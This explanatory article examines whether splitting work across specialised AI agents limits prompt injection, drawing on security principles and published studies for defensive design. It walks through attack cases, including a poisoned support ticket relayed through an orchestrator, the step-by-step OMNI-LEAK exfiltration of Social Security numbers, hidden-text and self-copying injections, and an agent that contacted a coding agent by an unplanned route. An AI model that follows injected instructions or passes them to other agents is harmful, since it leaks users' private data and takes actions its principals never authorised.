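# Splitting a task across specialised AI agents as a security measure: what it limits and when it fails

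## What is being split, and what is the attacker trying to reach?

Splitting a task across specialised AI agents means dividing one job among several language-model programs, each with its own instructions and tools and, in the designs that matter for security, its own permissions. Some engineers propose this as a defence because an agent that reads text from strangers and also has powerful tools can end up following the strangers' instructions. An attacker who takes control of an agent with a narrow job and few permissions should gain less, but this depends on how the agents are connected.

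### Agents, tools and the context window

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. Software gives the model a task, and the model writes a request, such as to search the web or open a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes the research feature in the company's Claude assistant, similarly defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's context window holds all the text it is given at each step, up to a maximum size. This text consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier steps and whatever the tools returned.

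The loop makes mistakes more harmful. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, points out that many failures of a standalone model end at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a bad output can call a tool, the tool can change a file or send a message, and the changed state then returns to the context window and shapes the next step.

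Outside text can influence a model because of how software assembles the context window. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where the model *F* receives a prompt *p* describing the task, joined end to end with *d*, the material to work on. Nothing in the joined string forces the model to treat *d* only as material. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping command and data apart, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 note by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this remedy does not carry over to language models because a model only predicts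 the next token from the text so far and has no such separation to enforce.

David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV against a list of requirements. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. In this example, the damage is one undeserved interview. If the model can call tools, David C says the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do by using those tools directly.

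Developers label each stretch of text that current models receive with tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. These tags are meant to determine how much authority the text carries. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations alone. When they applied the classifier to text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag, it still classified the text mainly as user text, with probabilities of about 79% to 88% in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of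 the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

Better training may well lower those figures, but it would not create the missing separation. David C expects that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers have prevented SQL injection. That expectation is the main reason to look at the structure around the model.

### How designers divide the work

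In one common arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task into parts and calls sub-agents much as it would call any other tool. It sends each sub-agent a description of one part and gets back a result. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes this as a main agent through which all routing passes. A simpler arrangement is a fixed chain, in which agents run one after another in an order the developer chose beforehand. In the loosest arrangements, agents message one another directly. Microsoft's Agent Framework offers a group chat, in which agents share a single conversation, and a pattern in which one agent transfers control to the next as the context requires. The arrangement determines which agents' output each agent reads, and therefore which routes hostile text can take.

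Most published reasons for dividing work among agents have little to do with hostile text. In Anthropic's research feature, for example, a lead agent plans the search, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context window, and writes up what they return. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, this system found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step did not. On an internal test of research tasks, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a lone Opus 4 by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes the gain mostly to the extra tokens the system can use across several context windows, about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat uses.

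Limiting permissions is among the reasons given for splitting a task across agents, usually as one item on a list. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives five benefits. Four concern a tidier main context, reuse, specialisation and cost, and the other is that a developer can limit which tools a sub-agent may use. What an attacker can reach depends heavily on whether anyone sets that limit. Of the built-in sub-agents, the one for exploring code cannot write or edit files, while the general-purpose one gets every tool available to sub-agents. Although the two would look alike on a diagram of the system, an attacker would gain much more by hijacking the general-purpose one.

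Microsoft's *Quick Reference*, a short guide for organisations adopting agents, puts security first among the reasons for using several agents. It advises starting with one and moving to several only for hard security or compliance boundaries, separate owning teams, or planned modular growth. Performance results give some support to starting with one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, holding tools, prompts and computing resources constant. Coordination brought diminishing returns once the single agent was already good at the task, and it seemed to add overhead to work that relied heavily on tools. Designs without central checking also tended to propagate errors more than centrally coordinated ones. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* reports that important details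 are often lost or summarised away after several passes through an orchestrator. As single models improve, performance may justify fewer splits than it did in 2025, so a split made for security will more often have to be justified by its security benefits alone.

### The outsider and the user

Two different people might attack such a system, and a defence against one of them can be useless against the other.

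The outsider attacks without logging in, by planting text in something the system will read. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of this threat, in which the user and the user's agent are honest but the attacker controls or influences an outside service or agent that the user's agent deals with. The attacker might want credit card details or a transfer of funds to their own account.

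An attacker's reach is all the tools and data that the attacker can come to control or read, starting from one place where hostile text enters. For an assistant that reads incoming mail, opens the user's files and sends messages, that place is the inbox, because anyone with the address can write to it. From there, the attacker can reach every file the assistant can open and can mail those files out. If the assistant could only sort mail into folders, the same hostile text would reach only the folders, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

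The other attacker is the user, who asks the system for something harmful, such as help with a crime. This attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because the system already takes instructions from the user. The obstacle is the model's training to refuse. Jacob and colleagues likewise distinguish prompt injection, which makes a model depart from its task, from jailbreaking, which undermines its safety training. A split that keeps outsiders away from the email tool doesn't stop a user who is entitled to use it. It might even help a malicious user, because each agent sees only part of the request.

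Neither description covers information that is simply false. A fake review praising a bad product may lead a shopping agent to buy it, even though the review contains no instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model, and a system that stops injected commands can still act on false information.

### Where the security idea comes from

Security engineers worked out the reasoning behind the split long before language models existed. The oldest part is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The page still serves for teaching, as in the slides that Levchenko prepared for a university security course, *Principles* (2017). The reason it gives is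 modest: the rule chiefly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. (The same list has an entry for "separation of privilege", which is a different idea from the privilege separation described below. It means requiring two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box.)

Least privilege leaves a problem unsolved when a program legitimately needs two kinds of privilege. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler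 had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from both the operators and the user, and it could not indicate which authority a given write relied on. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user without a token for the billing file would have had none to pass to the compiler.

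An agent that holds its owner's permissions while reading a stranger's email is in the same position as the compiler. Hardy could fix the compiler, but the agent is harder to fix. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers cannot remove the confusion, so they should reduce its likelihood and impact. He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

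Privilege separation divides a program so that the part exposed to attackers holds little power and must send requests to a small trusted part for anything more. The classic example is OpenSSH, free software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server accepts connections from anyone on the internet, yet it needs superuser rights, which give control of the whole machine, throughout each session. A single bug in the code that handled network traffic could therefore give an attacker that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused identity and can see only an empty directory in the file system. A small privileged process, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights and waits for requests.

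The interface between the two is a trust boundary, a point where information passes from a part exposed to untrusted content to a part with more authority. Provos and colleagues kept it narrow by having the monitor accept only a short table of request types, with the stage of the login determining which are valid. At the start, the child may request only a digital signature and the numbers it needs to set up encryption. It may then ask whether a user name is valid, and it may submit a password for checking only after that. The monitor decides whether the login succeeds, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid request. The server's private key never crosses the boundary, because the child sends a value to sign and receives only the signature. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's rights.

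Counting third-party libraries, 67.7% of the lines of code ran without privilege after the split, as did 75% of OpenSSH's own code. The monitor itself took 900 lines. Login times barely rose, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds with compression on. Provos and colleagues call their inference from line counts to security back-of-the-envelope, since it assumes that bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code. Their review of actual flaws is better evidence. With the split in place, several bugs that had exposed the whole machine, including one in a third-party compression library, would have given an attacker control of only the unprivileged child process. Some of these bugs were unknown when they designed the split. An attacker who captured the child could still open connections to other machines on the local network or try to exhaust the server's resources.

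Researchers have since applied the design to agents, with one agent that reads untrusted text and another that chooses the actions. In OpenSSH, the monitor is ordinary code that checks requests of a fixed form, so an attacker may find a bug in it but cannot redirect it with written instructions. Agent systems do not automatically have this protection. If the privileged part is itself a language model and receives requests as free text, a request can be a prompt injection.

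### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers test these systems by attacking them and counting the results, because counting lines of code reveals little about a system whose behaviour comes mostly from a model. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. If a tester plants hostile text in 100 runs and the agent leaks a file in 12, the rate is 12%. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, measure utility both with and without an attack under way.

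Attack success rates are the less trustworthy of the two measures, because they depend on how hard the testers tried. Many defences do well against a fixed set of known attacks but fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Rates are also risky to compare between studies. Baek and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed used different metrics and mostly tested single agents, so there is less direct evidence about split systems than the size of the literature suggests. The rate also ignores severity. A wrongly approved CV and a stolen customer database each count as one success, so a split could cut the attacker's reach to almost nothing without changing the rate.

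## When does splitting a task reduce what an attacker can reach?

Splitting a task reduces an attacker's reach when some tools or data are available only to agents that the attacker's text cannot influence. A simple diagram is enough to check this, with each agent as a point and an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* if *j* may act on text that *i* writes. Text planted by an attacker can influence the agent that reads it, and may also influence any agent that can be reached from there by following the arrows.

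### Following the arrows

Let *T*(*j*) be the tools that agent *j* can use and *D*(*j*) the data it can see, including whatever other agents send it. If hostile text enters at agent *e*, the attacker's reach is:

*Reach*(*e*) is the union of *T*(*j*) ∪ *D*(*j*) over every agent *j* that is either *e* or reachable from *e* by following one or more arrows.

If the arrows lead from *e* to every agent, this union contains all the agents' tools and data. A single agent holding all of them would give an attacker the same reach, so the split gains nothing, however many agents there are. The reach shrinks only if some tool or data belongs solely to agents that the arrows do not lead to. The designer therefore has to withhold some tools from the exposed agent and also cut the arrows that lead to the agents holding those tools. Narrowing an arrow until it cannot carry an instruction can also work.

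Security researchers have used similar graphs. *SoK* (2025, short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of trust and authorisation among agents, cites work that measures an action's "blast radius" as all the resources someone can access within a graph of permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds its graph while the system runs, adding a point for each tool call and an arrow for each transfer of information. In its example, a user asks an agent that handles text messages to read a new message. The message says to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, a workplace chat program, and the first agent forwards the request. The first agent does not manage the phone's settings, but it can write to an agent that does. In another *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that the damage generally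 depends on which agents an attacker can reach and how much authority the attacker can reach through each one.

This worst-case model assumes that whoever controls one agent's text will also control the next agent, but real models often ignore injected instructions or drop them when summarising. *Trident* (2026), which mainly presents a defence, also compares two undefended systems built on GPT-4.1, an older model. In the first, a single agent had all the tools. In the second, a coordinator gave subtasks to experts, each of which could read widely but change only its own resources, such as the calendar. Attacks succeeded in 77.8% of 90 runs against the single agent and in 36.7% against the split system. The split system also completed fewer legitimate tasks without an attack, 68.9% against 80.0%. Injected text appeared in the experts' reports in only 17 of the 90 runs, about half the number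 of successful attacks, so some attacks probably worked inside the expert that first read the text. Dividing the permissions made attacks fail more often, but the coordinator still read free text and could call on every expert. The test used only one style of attack, so a persistent attacker might do better.

### A support system with four tools

Suppose an online shop's support system has four tools, which read tickets, read customer records, issue refunds and send email. An attacker opens an account, as any customer can, and submits a ticket containing hidden instructions.

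If one agent has all four tools, the attacker can reach all of them. The ticket might tell the agent to look up another customer's record and email it to the attacker.

Now suppose an engineer gives each tool to a separate agent and adds an orchestrator that relays free text among them. The ticket agent can now only read tickets and report the request in each one. But it might report that the customer needs their account details sent to a new address. The orchestrator treats this as an ordinary finding, so it asks the records agent for the details and the email agent to send them. The arrows lead from the ticket agent to the orchestrator and from there to every other agent, so the reach is still 4 of 4, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions. Yang and colleagues describe a published attack of this kind, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that writes code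 or sends email, and they note that each step may appear valid on its own.

Removing one connection between agents helps a little. If the refund agent accepts orders only from a form that staff fill in, the attacker can reach three of the four tools instead of all four. Those three still let the attacker look up customer records and mail them out, so this change does nothing against data theft, and the number of reachable tools is only a rough guide to the harm.

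A stronger design limits what the ticket agent can pass on. The agent may output only an order number and a category from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "late delivery". Ordinary software checks that the category is on the list and that the order belongs to the customer who was logged in when the ticket arrived. The software then passes those two values to the other agents, which never see the ticket and send nothing back. Injected instructions now reach 1 of 4 tools. The ban on replies matters because a records agent that sent back a customer's address, perhaps to help with sorting, would expose it to an agent the attacker may control.

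The attacker can still choose the category. They can get a question labelled "refund", and the refund agent may then pay out on their own order. The order check prevents this for other people's orders. The shop still needs a rule for when a refund is due, just as it would if customers picked the category from a menu. The design also makes the system less useful, because an email agent that has never seen the question can send only a standard reply. Adding more fields to the handoff would improve the replies but give the attacker more to choose.

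The last design keeps this restricted handoff, but all four agents run with one shared key that the shop's servers accept for every tool. The ticket agent can also run code, which it uses to open attachments. Hidden instructions could make it run a program that finds the key and calls the refund service directly, bypassing the handoff and the refund agent. The reach is 4 of 4 again, even though the arrows are the same as in the design where it was 1 of 4.

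In this case, *T*(*j*) has to include everything agent *j* can do with any credential it can obtain, as well as the tools on its official list. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the company's corresponding rule that the environment an agent runs in should never hold "a credential worth stealing". It isn't always obvious that an agent can run code. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) warns that even a single-purpose tool, such as one that checks whether another computer responds, may let an attacker run other commands on the machine.

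| Design | Tools that instructions in a ticket can reach | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 4 of 4 | The agent that reads the ticket has every tool |
| Four agents, free text through an orchestrator | 4 of 4 | The arrows lead to every agent |
| Four agents, one-way handoff of a category and a checked order number | 1 of 4 | Instructions cannot pass, but the attacker can choose the category |
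| The same handoff, with a shared key and an agent that runs code | 4 of 4 | The key gives access to every tool without any message |

### Powers, data in view and entry points

Splitting a task across agents can reduce what each agent can do and what data it can see, but it can also increase the number of places where hostile text can enter.

Powers are the easiest to reduce, because a developer can leave a tool off an agent's list and withhold the credential for it. Reducing the data an agent can see also requires controlling what the agents send one another. Zhang and colleagues propose a design in which a persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a fresh agent that receives only the details the task needs. If a web page takes over the fresh agent, the attacker can steal those details but not the whole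 profile. The system discards the fresh agent when the task ends, which also ends the attacker's influence unless hostile text gets back to the persistent agent in the result. A filter checks the result for such text.

Without such limits, agents tend to overshare. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 invented scenarios involving private records in healthcare, finance, law and business. Systems with several agents revealed data they should have withheld in 27.2% of final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents, but the messages between agents contained such data in 68.8% of runs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then gave the user an appointment confirmation with no leaked data.

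El Yagoubi and colleagues count any field that the task did not require as an internal leak, even if no outsider saw it. A single agent has no internal messages, so they treat only the final-output figures as a fair comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems. The results do show that giving agents separate jobs does not by itself keep private data away from agents that don't need it.

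Entry points are easy to overlook. In the shop, each customer record contains a delivery note written by the customer. Suppose that, in the design with the restricted handoff, the records, refund and email agents still exchange free text with one another. An attacker who hides instructions in the delivery note starts at the records agent and reaches 3 of 4 tools, all except reading tickets. The single agent had this entry point too, but it gave an attacker little extra, because a ticket already gave access to everything. After the split, the note lets an attacker bypass the restricted handoff. The shop therefore has to work out the reach from every place where an outsider can write, and judge the design by the largest result.

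Splitting a task can also add entry points. If the agents share a file of notes, hostile text in the file can influence every agent that later reads it. Yang and colleagues note that shared memory can preserve an attacker's influence after the original source is gone.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The reach model shows what an attacker could use, but not which combinations are dangerous. Two rules of thumb from 2025 address this.

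The first comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can tell it to fetch the data and send it out. His example is a GitHub connector, a package of tools that lets an agent work with the code-hosting site. The agent could read public issue reports, which anyone can write, read private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes containing what it had found in those repositories. An agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click. Willison says vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. No single vendor can do this when users combine tools from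 different sources.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If a ticket persuades an agent to issue a refund, the shop loses money without any private data leaving. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this as well. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
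- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or an account. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, without its context window being cleared, it should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. The developer can remove any one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also move from one permitted pair of properties to another within a session. It could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided its ability to communicate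 is switched off before it opens them and stays off.

### How the dangerous combination re-forms

A system can be unsafe even if no single agent in it has all three properties. The shop's orchestrator design is an example. The ticket agent processes untrustworthy input but has neither of the other two properties. The records agent has access to private data, the email agent can communicate externally, and the refund agent can both use a sensitive system and change state. The orchestrator has no tools of its own. If a reviewer judges each agent by its own sources and tools, every agent passes, yet a ticket can still cause the system to send a customer's record outside the company.

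The properties spread when agents exchange text. The email agent processes untrustworthy input once the ticket agent's report reaches it through the orchestrator, and it can also see private data once the records agent's answer arrives. The ticket agent gains indirect use of the email tool because it can influence the email agent. A reviewer therefore has to apply the Rule of Two to all the agents that the arrows lead to from each entry point, taken together. Sessions that share memory also have to be reviewed together. An agent might read a hostile page in one session, save a note to its memory, and read the note in a later session alongside private files and an email tool. Each session on its own might seem to comply, especially if the reviewer doesn't count writing to memory as a change of state.

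Security researchers have demonstrated attacks in which a compromised agent uses another agent's abilities. Willison (2025) reports that PromptArmor, a security company, used one against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. These led the main agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by having a browser sub-agent visit a malicious site. *The Dark Side of LLMs* describes an attack in which a poisoned document reaches an agent that cannot run commands on the computer, and that agent sends the request to another agent that can.

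*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises the problem. If a forbidden outcome *f* requires capabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two agents have one each, neither can reach *f* alone, but they can if they combine their capabilities. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that computer scientists already knew of similar effects in other systems. The proof assumes that the agents combine their capabilities, but whether they do in a real system depends on what they can pass to each other. The shop's ticket and email agents combine capabilities when an orchestrator relays free text between them, though a restricted handoff largely prevents this. The theorem therefore shows that checking each agent alone can't establish that a system is safe, but it doesn't show that every multi-agent system is unsafe.

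A system can also contain arrows that no designer drew. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helped with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document, and the worst outcome his team could think of was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel. In November 2025, the team moved it to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, with no human present, the agent found the cause of the fault and messaged a second agent that could write code to ask for a fix. No attacker was involved, and a person reviewed the fix before it went into production. But the agent's permission to post in Slack had always been an arrow to the coding agent, even though the older model had never used it. A reviewer who draws only the messages that agents normally send will miss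 such arrows.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to that label for an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state, because such an agent can do harm without access to anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the user's security, private or not. On that reading, an agent without access to sensitive systems can change state and communicate only where the results cannot cause serious harm, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

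Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive. A developer might class the shop's email agent as having no sensitive access because it cannot look up customer records, but an attacker who controlled it could send customers fraudulent messages from the shop's address. On Ayzenberg's reading, the mail account is a sensitive system, so the email agent should not read untrusted text without supervision.

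Meta acknowledges that human approval can fail because users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that it suits some jobs badly, such as background processes. If the shop's staff had to approve every email, they would lose much of the time the system was meant to save. The rule also does not stop an agent from giving its user false information. A hijacked ticket agent with no other tools could still write a misleading summary that persuades an employee to approve a refund. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other established principles.

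Willison nevertheless called the rule the best practical advice available to developers who have no reliable defence against prompt injection. He had just read a study in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

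## Why do several agents built on the same insecure pattern stay vulnerable?

A developer can build a multi-agent system by copying one agent design and changing the job description. Each copy puts its own instructions and any outside text it reads into a single context window. It treats a message from another agent as a request from its user, and only a sentence in its instructions keeps it to its job. One such agent is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and using several does not fix this, because text that takes over one agent can reach the next as an ordinary request.

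### The insecure pattern

The trust between agents comes from how software starts a sub-agent. A sub-agent usually has no human user, so the orchestrator's message goes where the user's request would be in the context window, and the model is trained to follow requests there. The sub-agent can't tell from the message whether the orchestrator wrote it to serve the user or because of something on a web page.

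A written rule, such as an instruction to handle only invoices, is a weak way to keep an agent in its role because the rule is only text, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent system that had such rules in its standing instructions. Four of the six agents were open to at least one attack that took them outside their role. When Nandy limited the tools available to each role, attackers could no longer gain extra privileges.

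How well a rule protects an agent also depends on its wording, in ways that are hard to predict. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which an agent summarised a web page containing hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by imitating a duck. With no rule against this, the agent followed the hidden instructions in 90% of 50 trials. It followed them in all 50 when its own instructions listed what not to do, and in 64% when they warned it to expect attacks. A strict definition of its role reduced this to zero. But when the page told the agent to take on a new identity, such as a sports analyst, the same definition failed in 36% of trials. The best rule overall combined the list of prohibitions with a prescribed response, and failed in 4% of trials or fewer. These agents had little power to do harm, and a real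 attacker could try many more wordings.

### From a database record to an outgoing email

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small office system to show how an injection in one agent's data reaches another agent's tool. An orchestrator calls on two sub-agents, one that turns questions into database queries and one that sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission to. For anyone else, the agent cannot tell that the table exists, so an attacker without permission cannot get the numbers by asking for them, however they phrase the request.

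The attacker only needs to be able to write to the public table. They might be a junior employee, or a customer whose complaint the company's software automatically adds to it. They put instructions in the department name field and wait.

1. An employee with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
2. The orchestrator passes the question to the database agent, which looks up the public records. The attacker's instructions enter its context window along with the answer.
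3. The database agent follows them. It is running with the employee's permissions, so it can now read the private table, and it collects the Social Security numbers.
4. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator, with a statement that they have to go to a certain email address before the request can proceed.
5. The orchestrator treats this as the next step of the task and tells the email agent to send them.
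6. The email agent sends them. It has never seen the database record, and sending what the orchestrator asks it to send is its job.

The database enforced its access rules correctly throughout. As with Hardy's compiler, the permission came from one person and the instruction from another.

Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times against each of five models, all now superseded. They varied the wording of the attack, the employee's question, the size of the database and whether the attacker knew the structure of the private table. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the system leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the conditions. GPT-4.1 leaked them once in 17 to 56 queries and Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them only once in its 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the table's structure from the attacker helped only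 a little.

Even a low leak rate can matter. Naik and colleagues estimate that if one query in 500 leaks the data, a company with 100 people could lose it within five days. That figure follows if each person makes one query a day, which gives 500 queries and an average of one leak. The chance of at least one leak in 500 queries is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The estimate assumes that all 100 people have access to the private table and that every query retrieves the poisoned record, so a real company might well go longer without a leak. But the measured rates are averages over ten attack wordings, and an attacker who found one that worked would keep using it.

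### Independent and shared failures

Making an attack pass through several agents gives less protection when the agents fail on the same attacks, because an attack that gets past one will probably get past the others.

Suppose an attack has to fool three agents in a row, and each agent, tested alone, falls for 30% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the attack gets through the whole chain with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7% of the time. If the same attacks fool all three agents, it gets through 30% of the time, and the second and third agents add no protection. Writing *A*₁ for the event that the attack fools the first agent, and so on, the general formula is:

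*P*(chain) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × *P*(*A*₃ given *A*₁ and *A*₂)

Suppose an attack must fool three agents in turn, and each is fooled 30% of the time when tested alone. The attack's success rate is the chance of fooling the first agent, which reads outside text, multiplied by the chance of fooling each later agent once the earlier ones have been fooled. If the agents fail independently, the two later chances are 0.3 each and the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. If their failures are fully shared, both chances are 1 and it succeeds 30% of the time. At 0.6 each, it would succeed 10.8% of the time. A developer who tests each agent separately doesn't measure these two chances. The attack's success rate can never exceed the first agent's failure rate, so making that agent harder to fool always lowers the maximum.

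An attacker can also try again. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 26 attempts against the 2.7% chain, or in two attempts against the 30% chain.

When several agents read outside text in parallel and an attacker needs to compromise only one, independent failures help the attacker. If each of five agents is compromised 5% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they always fail together, it stays at 5%. Using a different model for each agent could therefore strengthen a chain in which the attacker must compromise every agent, but also give an attacker more chances wherever hostile text enters.

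Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to be manipulated by the same text. But a model's output varies from run to run, and each agent rewrites what it passes on, so an attack can be lost before it reaches the last agent.

### Attacks that work on several models

The best evidence on shared failures comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. 8,648 attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude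 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel and, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

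A chain of models from different companies gives much less protection than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest, because an attack good enough to fool the strongest model has roughly an even chance or better against each of the others. Even identical models don't always fail together, since an attack that had worked once on a model did not always work on it again. For the Claude and GPT families, reruns succeeded at least half the time.

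These figures may overstate the overlap between models, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it to others. They could also see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which outsiders rarely can. Each test involved a single agent, so the results show whether the same text fools different models, but not whether it would still work after one model passed it to another.

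Strong models stop weak attacks, so it makes sense to put the strongest model where hostile text enters. Naik and colleagues tested this with two mixed teams. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the sub-agents and GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator, the system leaked data at most once in 84 queries, and under most conditions not at all. With the models swapped, it leaked data once in every 6 to 16 queries. The stronger model gave little protection as orchestrator because the injection had already taken over the database agent before anything reached the orchestrator.

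### How messages change between agents

Another reason Sonnet 4 did so badly as orchestrator was that GPT-4.1-mini, the database agent, restated the injected instruction in its own words, which hid the instruction's purpose. Sonnet 4 had often recognised the original attacks as suspicious, but here it never saw the original wording.

Rewriting can also stop an attack. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, a single agent with a tool for checking whether another computer responds ran a malicious command that the attacker had attached to the computer's address. In tests with three models, when the work was split between two agents, the agent with the tool kept the address and dropped the command. But the attack still worked with two agents when the tool was more flexible, such as a file-search program that can itself run commands. The attack was more likely to succeed when its harmful part looked like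 a normal part of the job.

Qiao and colleagues saw something similar when they put several agents in a group chat and told one of them a secret. Prompt injection mostly failed to extract the secret, and in the one case where the agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it. The researchers also found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on the others. They used a small Llama 3 model and only three to five runs per test, so these results are suggestive at most.

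One early way to keep an attack from getting lost between agents was to make it copy itself. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari planted text that told each agent to include the same text in its output, so it spread from agent to agent. With GPT-4o, the agents then took harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

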